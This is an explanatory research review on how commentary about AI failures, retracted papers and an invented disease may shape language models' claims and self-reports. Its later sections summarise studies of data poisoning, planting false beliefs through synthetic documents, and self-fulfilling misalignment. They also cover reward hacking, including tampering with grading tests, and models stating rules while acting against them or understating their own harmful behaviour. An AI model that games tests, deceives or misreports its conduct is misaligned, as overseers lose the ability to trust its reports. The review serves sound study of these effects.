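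Researchers could answer the question properly by labeling a sample of articles on AI failures as primary evidence or secondary literature, running several filters on them and comparing what remains. The filters and many of the articles are public.

### How much of a corpus this literature could be

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a corpus contains 100,000 articles on AI risk, each 6,000 tokens long:

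100,000 × 6,000 = 0.6 billion tokens

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.006%. One pretraining experiment used a dose of 1%, about 170 times as much.

The figure of 6,000 tokens per article may be too low for full papers. The academic PDFs available to the Olmo team averaged about 9,600, although letters and editorials are much shorter. With 9,600 tokens per article and seven copies of each, the share would rise to 0.07%. The number of articles could also be too high. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found 11,628 records on language models in health care, including many that aren't about risk. The calculation leaves out news stories and blog posts, which may repeat the same claims more often than journals do.

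Documents that make up a tiny share of a training corpus can still supply most of its text on a narrow subject. A corpus may contain millions of pages about chatbots but only a few dozen about hallucinations in discharge summaries, and reviews could easily outnumber original studies among those few dozen.

### What happens to retractions

When a journal retracts an article, it publishes a separate notice and usually marks the original, for example by adding "RETRACTED" to the title. Neither step changes existing copies. A crawler could have copied the *Cureus* review with 25 placeholder studies at any time in the 158 days before its retraction.

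Deduplication can preserve a correction or remove it. Suppose a journal adds a 12-word warning to the top of a 4,500-word article. The two versions would share about 99.7% of their five-word sequences, so a developer looking for near copies would probably keep only one. The Olmo team kept whichever web page its source had crawled most recently, which favours the version with the warning. But the team searched for near copies separately in 32 parts of its collection, so both versions could survive if they were in different parts.

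The notice would remain as a separate document because it shares little text with the article. A model could learn the article's claims without connecting them to the notice.

Old versions of articles can also survive because crawlers return to the same sites. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus from 26 crawls of German academic websites, reports that 58% of its unique PDF texts appeared in more than one crawl. Its developers removed only exact copies at the text stage, so an article that later gained a retraction mark would count as a new text, and the unmarked version would stay.

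### Whether models know about retractions

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models that had no web access. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention, and asked whether each had been retracted. All the retractions dated from before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended. (For DeepSeek R1, that end date was only suspected.)

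| Model | Retractions identified (of 161) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 88% |

All three models failed to recognize the same 125 articles as retracted. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, their detailed explanations were often wrong. They rarely claimed a retraction falsely, doing so in 28 of nearly 49,000 answers based on the titles and abstracts of other articles.

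The models had evidently learned something about retractions, since they identified 12–18% of the retracted articles but flagged fewer than 0.1% of the others. The test may underestimate how much they had learned, because they were instructed to answer from the title and abstract. A model that had learned about a retraction could therefore still answer no, and many answers said only that the supplied text did not mention one.

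Thelwall chose famous articles to give the models their best chance, so the models would probably do worse on obscure ones. The result doesn't apply to chatbots that search the web, because they can look for a notice. But this only helps if they run the search and the page they find carries the correction.

### The invented disease bixonimania

A Swedish experiment followed a false medical claim from blog posts to chatbots and a journal. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid discolouration supposedly linked to blue light from screens. She told Scientific American that she wanted to show her students how web text ends up in language models (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

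The main events were:

- In March 2024 she published two blog posts about the disease, according to aicentral, in *Bixonimania*. Two fake preprints followed.
- In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.
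- On 27 November 2024 *Cureus* published a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The authors, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints.
- On 30 March 2026 *Cureus* retracted the study, after *Nature* had contacted the journal.

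The preprints contained many warnings. One stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A quality filter could easily miss such warnings. The three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested can process only 512 tokens at a time, so text near the end of a paper might never affect its score.

The retraction came 16 months after publication. A developer whose web text ended on 31 December 2024, as the Olmo team's did, could have collected the article but not the retraction.

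### Training or retrieval

The timing suggests that the first chatbot answers came from retrieval. Developers need months to collect text, train a model and release it. For example, the Olmo team's web text ended about a year before *Olmo 3* appeared. But a search tool can find a blog post within days. Copilot, one of the chatbots that repeated the claim, was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine.

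The preprint that Banchhor and colleagues cited has an identifier beginning with 202405, which suggests that it dates from May 2024. If so, the chatbots' April answers can't have come from it. They could have come from the March blog posts or perhaps from the other preprint. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann writes that chatbots repeated the claim within weeks of the fake studies, but at least some chatbots apparently repeated it before the cited preprint existed.

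Osmanovic Thunström emphasises Common Crawl and training, but she also mentions live web access as a factor. She says she noticed "immediately" that the chatbots had picked up her blog posts, which fits retrieval better than training. aicentral states that training pipelines took in the preprints but offers no evidence from any corpus.

The questions may also have contained part of the answer. Some testers asked about bixonimania by name, and a chatbot can invent a description of an unfamiliar word. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screens and blue light.

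The experiment shows that chatbots could repeat an obviously false medical claim, and that a journal article's authors and reviewers could miss the same warnings. It can't show which route the claim took to each chatbot. It also can't show how often an ordinary patient would have seen the claim, because the published accounts give examples rather than rates. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made the models more confident. That is plausible, but nobody compared the models' answers with and without the article.

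An invented disease is also an unusually easy case for false information. No genuine studies of bixonimania existed in 2024 to contradict the blog posts, whereas a false claim about AI errors in medicine would compete with thousands of other documents.

Later answers are even harder to trace. Tangermann reports that in 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that the disease was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. Different search results could explain the change, but so could random variation between a model's answers.

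Researchers could separate the two routes by asking the same model about bixonimania with web access on and off, and by searching a public training corpus for the word. A new test would need another made-up disease, because bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page and many articles explain that it is fake.

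## How models learn a claim that many documents repeat

A claim about AI errors usually has competing versions, unlike the bixonimania story. Pretraining gives the highest probability to the version that fits the corpus best, which is often the most common one, even if another is more accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose that a corpus contains 100 documents about hallucinations in discharge summaries. Ninety give a short version, that 40% of AI-written summaries contain hallucinations. Ten give the full finding, that ChatGPT-4 hallucinated in eight of 20 summaries at one psychiatric hospital. (The 90 and the 10 are invented.) If p is the probability that the model assigns to the short version, its average loss on these documents is:

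−0.9 × log p − 0.1 × log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when p is 0.9. A model that gave the full finding a probability of 90% would have a loss of about 2.08, so training would push it back towards the short version, regardless of which version is true.

A chatbot that always chose the most probable answer would give the short version every time, rather than nine times in ten. But the probabilities depend on the question. If eight of the ten full documents discuss how many summaries the researchers tested, and only two of the 90 short ones do, a question about that number could make the full version more probable.

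| Question | Matching short documents | Matching full documents | Probability of the full finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do AI-written discharge summaries contain hallucinations? | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| How many summaries did the researchers test, and how many contained hallucinations? | 2 | 8 | 80% |

Asking about the hospital or the version of ChatGPT could have a similar effect, but someone who has seen only the short form of the claim may not know there are details to ask for.

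Real models don't count matching documents like this, and post-training can change their default answers. For example, a developer could reward a model for giving the sample size with every percentage.

### Errors that agree with one another

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours correct text when correct and false versions are equally common. The experiments trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solutions 50% of the probability.

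When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59%. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, it gave the correct ones only about 49%. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar difference.

The false rule's share of the corpus also mattered. When 60% of the solutions followed it, the model assigned the false version a higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, this rose to 90% of pairs. Random errors were less harmful. Even with four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the model gave the correct solutions 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given them by matching the proportions in the corpus.

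A mistake that commentators all copy from one review resembles the false rule, while their independent slips resemble the random errors. Citation laundering may therefore produce the kind of error that training is least likely to filter out. However, training still somewhat favored the correct version over one false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a calculation, so consistency alone doesn't explain the results. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

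### Recall and the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

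Questions with few relevant documents might simply be harder, so the team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents caused the difference. The document counts were rough, though, because only a third of the 300 documents the team read contained enough information to answer the question.

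Newer models still depend on frequency. For *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored 8,913 references for accuracy and relevance. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

quality = σ(α × log₁₀P + β × log₁₀S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. On this fit, making a model ten times as large improves recall as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600 (10^(1.48/0.46)). The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality.

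How well large models perform still depends on how much has been written about a topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32.

Larger models recalled papers with fewer citations. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A small model may therefore recall a widely cited review but not the little-cited study it draws on.

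The study is observational and uses the number of works on a topic as a proxy for the amount of training text. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, although the other four authors tested its accuracy without him.

### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model might compensate for a popular error by learning more from reliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They gave famous people made-up aliases, then trained a model on definitions of the aliases together with questions and answers about the people. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

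The team then trained the model on new definitions, this time without any questions. It learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, although nothing in the new text showed which tag was reliable. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. In one test, however, the model learned even more from definitions with a tag it had never seen, and the team could not explain why.

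In this experiment, a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training text. A review that repeats a popular error would also agree with much of the other text, while the original study might not. If models learn which sources are reliable this way from an ordinary corpus, they could learn to rely more on the review than on the study. The experiment didn't test this, because its unreliable source was never popular.

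Developers can also label sources directly. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text. The addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source, and adding an address to a question could then steer the model's answer. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for quality or topic did not noticeably change training speed. These results show that a model can connect text with its source, but not that it gives more weight to accurate sources.

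Repetition can also matter more than the source when a model reads documents while answering. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. Most of the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. When the team showed a social media account's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's.

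The second copy came from the same account, so it added no new evidence. When the team instead named two accounts above a single table, the models kept to the government's version. They apparently responded to repeated text rather than the number of sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model.

A search that returns nine commentaries and one original study could cause the same problem. But the 13 models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a system that compares the documents step by step might do better.

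### Small amounts of false medical text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training corpus with false medical text. The resulting models were more likely to make medical errors. Artsi and colleagues report that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

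That share, 0.001%, is smaller than the 0.006% of a corpus that articles on AI risk might fill in the earlier illustration. But 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is still 100 million tokens, so the result doesn't show that one bad commentary can change a model's answers. It also may not apply to a correct figure repeated without its sample size, because the team planted deliberate falsehoods.

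### Facts taught through synthetic documents

Researchers can teach a model a false fact by generating thousands of documents that treat it as true and training the model on them. They say the model "believes" the fact if it then behaves as though the fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 documents for each. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

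The model used most of these facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It also kept to them when the team told it that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense. Most of the beliefs persisted even after a second model argued against each fact over four turns of conversation. The exceptions were mainly blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. A chatbot error rate is much more plausible, so a model might hold to it more firmly.

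Several details of the experiments bear on repeated commentary:

- The false beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A corpus may contain far fewer documents on a narrow AI failure, but these facts often had to displace something the model had already learned.
- More varied documents made the model apply a fact more widely, even when their total number stayed the same. Commentaries written for different journals offer this kind of variety, and deduplication leaves it in place.
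- Crediting the claims to real institutions, fictional ones or none made no difference. This is evidence against the idea that models learn more from text that looks authoritative, although replacing technical terms with everyday language did weaken some beliefs.

The team also used a smaller model to look for a pattern of internal activity that separated false facts from true ones. The pattern they found identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones.

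In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared this method with one that needs less compute. They trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts in 86% of answers to simple questions, without mentioning the prompt as its source.

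These beliefs were less stable than those taught separately through documents. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The model kept the separately taught beliefs more often. The user only asserted that such sources existed, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to an actual study.

In both projects, every document about a fact supported it, and the model trained on these documents after its main training. Commentary in an ordinary corpus is less uniform, and it competes with the original studies from the start of training. The results show how firmly a model can hold a repeated claim, but not how often ordinary commentary produces such a belief.

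### The case that stronger models will check

A stronger model with web access may not need to rely on its memory. It can open the study of 20 discharge summaries and identify what the umbrella review left out. Current models can find errors in human work, and researchers already use them to extract data from original papers, as in *AutoAnalysis*.

Developers can also prompt a model to check conflicting evidence. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a model the conflicts between its first answer and the documents it was given. The prompt instructs the model to re-examine the documents and put accuracy above agreement with most sources. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made a model less dependent on its training text when it returned a relevant document.

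There is less evidence that reasoning helps when a model can't search. Slocum and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about its false beliefs, and this made almost no difference. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early on. They also found that larger models held the beliefs they were taught at least as firmly as smaller ones did. But these models were much weaker than today's best, and they couldn't look anything up.

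Systems that search can check a claim, which is a good reason to expect better answers from them, but only if they do check. A short claim with a precise percentage looks complete, so the user may not look for the original source, and the system may not search for it either.

### Tests on claims about AI

These experiments used trivia, scholarly references, invented people, maths problems, medical falsehoods and a range of made-up facts. None measured whether models repeat claims about AI failures without their qualifiers. Applying the results to commentary on AI risk is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because pretraining uses the same objective for every subject.

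The training data for *Olmo 3* is public, so researchers could test this directly. They could choose several claims like the 40% figure, count the short and full versions in the data, and question the model with web access off. Varying the wording of the questions would show whether the model had learned the full finding but didn't give it by default. If the model usually gave the full finding even where short versions were far more common, the 90-to-10 example would be a poor guide to how trained models answer.

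## What models learn about their own failures

Training text about AI failures could affect a model in four ways, and researchers have to measure each one separately. For invented citations in legal briefs, the four outcomes are:

- Statements about AI in general: the model gives a figure when someone asks how often chatbots invent cases.
- Self-report: the model gives a figure when someone asks how often it invents cases itself.
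- Self-prediction: the model sees a particular research question and estimates the chance that its own answer will cite an invented case.
- Behaviour: the model answers the question, and someone looks up the cases.

A model could correctly recall the published error rate of a 2023 chatbot and still misjudge its own. It could also describe its usual mistakes accurately and keep making them.

### Training on text about misaligned AI

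An AI system is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models do this partly because their training text describes AI systems doing it. A pretrained model given a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" may behave the way AI systems usually do in that text. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who has written about the idea, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

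Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. The four main versions differed in what they contained about AI:

- The baseline kept the text about AI that occurs naturally on the web.
- The filtered version had almost none. The team removed documents about AI and about menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which together made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
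- The misaligned-text version had the natural text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of its training text.
- The aligned-text version had a similar amount of added text about AI systems that behave well.

The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news articles, film plots and other kinds of writing. In each one, an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses either the aligned or the misaligned action.

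The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the synthetic documents.

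The team then gave every model the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-training results are for a prompt that described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Text about AI | Before post-training | Before, held-out questions | After post-training | After, held-out questions |
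|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned AI added only in the 50-billion-token stage | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Misaligned AI added only in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding text about aligned AI helped most by far. It reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, and the difference from the baseline remained after post-training. It also worked better than filtering out the natural text.

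The results for misaligned text are harder to interpret. When the team added it throughout training, misaligned choices rose by six points on the matching questions but did not rise on the held-out ones. After post-training, this model did better than the baseline (21% compared with 34%), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when they added the misaligned text late, the model stayed worse than the baseline even after post-training. They have no clear explanation of why the timing matters so much.

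The baseline's score of 45% may partly reflect the lack of any strong preference, since a model that picked options at random would score 50%. The baseline also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The team presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, which pulls such a model towards 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% could therefore come from this tendency rather than from the text about AI. Position can't explain the 74% score after the late additions, because it is well above chance. The team trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

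### Whether the effect applies to professional commentary

Professional commentary differs from these synthetic documents in ways that could matter. The documents describe an AI that understands a dilemma and chooses to deceive someone or seize power, while an article on discharge summaries describes a system that gets facts wrong without choosing to. A model might learn from the article that AI assistants make things up and then do so more often, but a test with two labelled options can't measure that. The models tested were also far weaker than current ones, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers use.

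The effect seems to depend on how closely the text matches the test. Tice's team also tried adding fiction about kind and trustworthy AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than documents about the tested scenarios. The team suggests that this may be mainly because the documents match the test questions more closely, and also because much of the text in stories is plot and scenery.

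Results have been weaker in larger models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same synthetic documents on a model similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on the same number about misaligned AI, then gave both reasoning training but no safety training. On the original questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most ordinary chat tests, the two versions scored similarly, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, scores did not differ significantly on average.

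OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made the subject of alignment more prominent in the model, whatever the AI in them did. If articles about invented citations worked the same way, they might even make a model more careful.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic used documents that were closer to commentary because they discussed a behaviour without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score while violating the intent of a request. Documents stating that Claude often does this raised the rate of reward hacking in one of their most capable models from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents stating that Claude never does it lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic post-training removed almost all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with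 the tests that grade a program, but some milder effects remained. The team used about 90 to 150 million tokens of documents that all made the same claim, and ordinary commentary is much less uniform.

These experiments show that descriptions of AI can change a model's behaviour under some conditions, but none isolates the effect of what doctors, lawyers and bankers write about AI failures. It is not yet known whether that writing changes models' behaviour or, if it does, in which direction.

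### Stated rules and actual choices

A model can repeat what it learned from documents while acting differently. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional trading world, where AI dispatchers follow a charter when choosing a crew for each run. They then trained them on 8,192 example decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

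When following the charter later meant choosing a more expensive crew, the largest model followed it 90% of the time. The team then changed 164 of the training examples, or 2%, to favour the cheaper crew over the charter, and repeated the training. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, both versions endorsed the charter at about the same rate, so someone who only asked them about their rules would have missed the change.

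A chatbot may warn users that language models invent references, because its training text and post-training examples contain that warning. It may still invent a reference in its next answer. The warning is true and useful, but it doesn't show that the model has become more accurate.

### What models report about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's description of its own behaviour is really about that model. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to a user who is wrong, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. The 12 model entries came from six developers and included three leading models run both with and without reasoning. For each situation, they measured how often the model showed the behaviour and compared that rate with the model's own estimate.

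When a model had only a description of each situation, its estimates of its own behaviour had almost no correlation with what it did (0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When a model saw the same questions but was asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation between its answers and its own behaviour was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.35. The leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

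Where a high rate would be harmful, models that had only the descriptions consistently estimated lower rates for themselves than for a generic AI agent, by 15 percentage points on average. A model's statement that it wouldn't do something harmful is therefore weak reassurance.

One of the nine evaluations measured accuracy in different academic subjects, which is closer to the failures in professional commentary. Models were mostly least accurate in the same subjects. A model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the average results of other models and 0.06 with its self-report. A hospital choosing a new model would learn more about the model's likely weak subjects from the results of similar models than from asking the model itself.

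Blandfort and Pawar think the models rely on a shared picture of AI assistants, learned from text about such assistants. Their explanation fits the results well, but it is an inference, because the experiment did not vary the training text. Similar post-training at different companies could also produce similar answers.

Models can sometimes describe their own habits without having read a description of them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of a behaviour without naming it and found that the models could then describe it. The 2025 paper found that a very small adjustment to a model's parameters was enough to produce this ability.

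The two sets of results are compatible. A habit that a researcher has just trained into a model may be unusually strong and simple, whereas an error rate is an average over many different situations. A model could describe the habit correctly and still have no reliable way to estimate its error rate.

### What models predict about their own errors

A forecast for a particular task is easier to check than a general self-description. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting any. All the models were overconfident. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

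In a second experiment, experience helped some models more than others. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the chance of success was 50%. Even after seeing how their earlier contracts turned out, the models predicted success more than half the time. Several Claude models and GPT-4.5 still earned much more by the end, mainly because they declined more contracts.

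Models were also overconfident in newer tests. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had three models forecast their success on 100 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. Each forecast in the table is the model's actual success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | About 86% | 13 points |
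| Tmax-9B | 55% | About 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | About 80% | 38 points |

GLM-5.2 is much larger than the other two and was the least overconfident. But the forecasts differ by only about nine points, while the success rates differ by 31, so GLM-5.2 looks better calibrated here mostly because it succeeds more often, not because its forecast is lower. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26. One task is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if both models were partly estimating how well AI does in general.

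Models can remain overconfident after starting a task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports that eight models, acting as agents in a physical or simulated setting, generally expected near-complete success before they began. They lowered their estimates as they worked but were still too confident near the end.

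The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that a model's rating of how much effort a task would take predicted its success better than its stated confidence did. Larger models' confidence was better calibrated on standard tasks but still poorly calibrated on hard ones. Models' ratings of their skill at a whole type of task are also comparatively unreliable, according to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025). Performance varied widely even between tasks that used the same dataset, so a model's overall error rate for "medicine" or "law" would leave out most of what a professional needs to know.

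Developers can train models to make better forecasts of their own performance. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, taught models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions improved those decisions without reducing the models' ability to solve problems. Models trained instead to copy the right decisions kept, on average, only about a third of their original performance in maths and a fifth in science. A forecast that was right before training could be wrong afterwards, so the team measured each model's abilities again.

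### Outdated descriptions of AI

A new model's training text describes older models. The umbrella review of May 2026, for example, still gives the training cutoffs of two old versions of ChatGPT. A model trained on many such articles might generate false claims that it can't search the web or that its knowledge ends in 2021. None of the studies above measured how often this happens. The closest evidence is the finding that models' self-reports resemble descriptions of AI assistants in general, which would be outdated if they came from old text.

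Post-training and instructions can correct some of these statements. A developer can tell the model its name, the date and which tools it has. An error rate is harder to supply because it varies by task and the developer has to measure it first.

A model that based its forecasts mainly on old commentary about weaker predecessors would expect to fail too often. The models in the forecasting studies instead underestimated how often they would fail. Commentary may therefore have little influence on forecasts, or something else may outweigh it, such as product marketing in the training text or post-training that rewards confident answers. *Position* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning made models' confidence less accurate. But most of the forecasts concerned programming and other computer tasks, so a model could still overestimate its errors in medicine or law, where published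 warnings are more common.

### Separating text, post-training and introspection

A model's accurate self-report could come from its training text, from post-training or from introspection, meaning access to information about itself that an outsider with the same documents would lack. Researchers can test each explanation by changing one of these sources and keeping the others the same.

Researchers can test the effect of pretraining text by changing the documents and keeping post-training identical, as Tice and colleagues did. They can test the effect of post-training by training copies of one pretrained model in different ways. The flattering bias in self-reports would be a good subject for these tests. If it appeared only after post-training, pretraining text alone would be an unlikely cause.

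The two stages can also interact, so a test after only one of them could mislead. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), two pretraining methods led to misalignment scores 2.8 points apart. After post-training designed to bring out the intended character, the gap was 18.2 points. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had trained on before it.

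If a model can introspect, meaning that it has special access to its own tendencies, its answers about itself should match its own behaviour better than that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no such advantage, with a correlation of 0.27 for a model's own behaviour and 0.25 for that of others. They also gave two models the same record of the first model's past behaviour, and the second predicted the first's behaviour better than the first did.

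This doesn't rule out other kinds of introspection. The models in Betley's study had no text describing their new habits, so they must have drawn on something that changed during training. To check whether this extends to errors, a researcher could train a model to make a particular mistake, such as misreading drug doses in one unit, without describing the mistake anywhere. If the model then predicted more errors for that unit than an otherwise identical model did, published text could not explain the difference.

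### An experiment on professional commentary

A direct test would train matched models on three versions of the same corpus:

- In the first version, researchers keep the professional literature on AI failures as it is.
- In the second, they remove it and add other articles from the same journals, so that the total amount of medical, legal and financial text stays the same.
- In the third, they correct it by restoring missing sample sizes, dates and model versions, and by removing claims that have no source.

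The corrected version needs a control, because editing also changes the style of a document. For the control, researchers could rewrite another copy of the articles to the same extent without changing any claims. They would also have to find and correct news stories and blog posts that repeat the articles' claims. Otherwise, a claim of a 40% hallucination rate could be removed from the journal articles but still appear many times in the corpus.

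The literature may fill only about 0.006% of a large corpus, so its natural share might have no detectable effect in a small experiment. Researchers could run the comparison at that share and again at 1%, the dose Tice and colleagues used. If an effect appeared only at 1%, it would show that the mechanism exists, but not that it matters in ordinary training. Each model in the Tice study cost about $35,000 to train, so training three versions three times each would cost roughly $315,000 per dose. Adding the text only at the end of training would be much cheaper, but late additions had a very different effect in that study, and real commentary is spread throughout a corpus.

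After identical post-training, the researchers would ask each model how often it makes errors on a list of specific tasks, with web access off. They would then have it do every task many times and count the errors. The mean absolute difference between the stated and measured rates is:

D = (1/T) × Σ |sₜ − mₜ|

T is the number of tasks, sₜ is the error rate that the model states for task t, and mₜ is the rate that the researchers measure. Here is an example with invented numbers:

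| Task | Stated error rate | Measured error rate | Stated minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a hospital stay | 40% | 10% | +30 points |
| Cite cases for a legal argument | 20% | 25% | −5 points |
| Explain a refused loan | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

The mean absolute difference is (30 + 5 + 20) / 3, or about 18 points. Comparing only the average stated rate (23%) with the average measured rate (22%) would make the model look almost perfect, even though a doctor would be too suspicious of its summaries and a loan officer would trust its explanations too much. The average signed difference is still worth reporting, because it shows whether a model's stated rates tend to be too high or too low.

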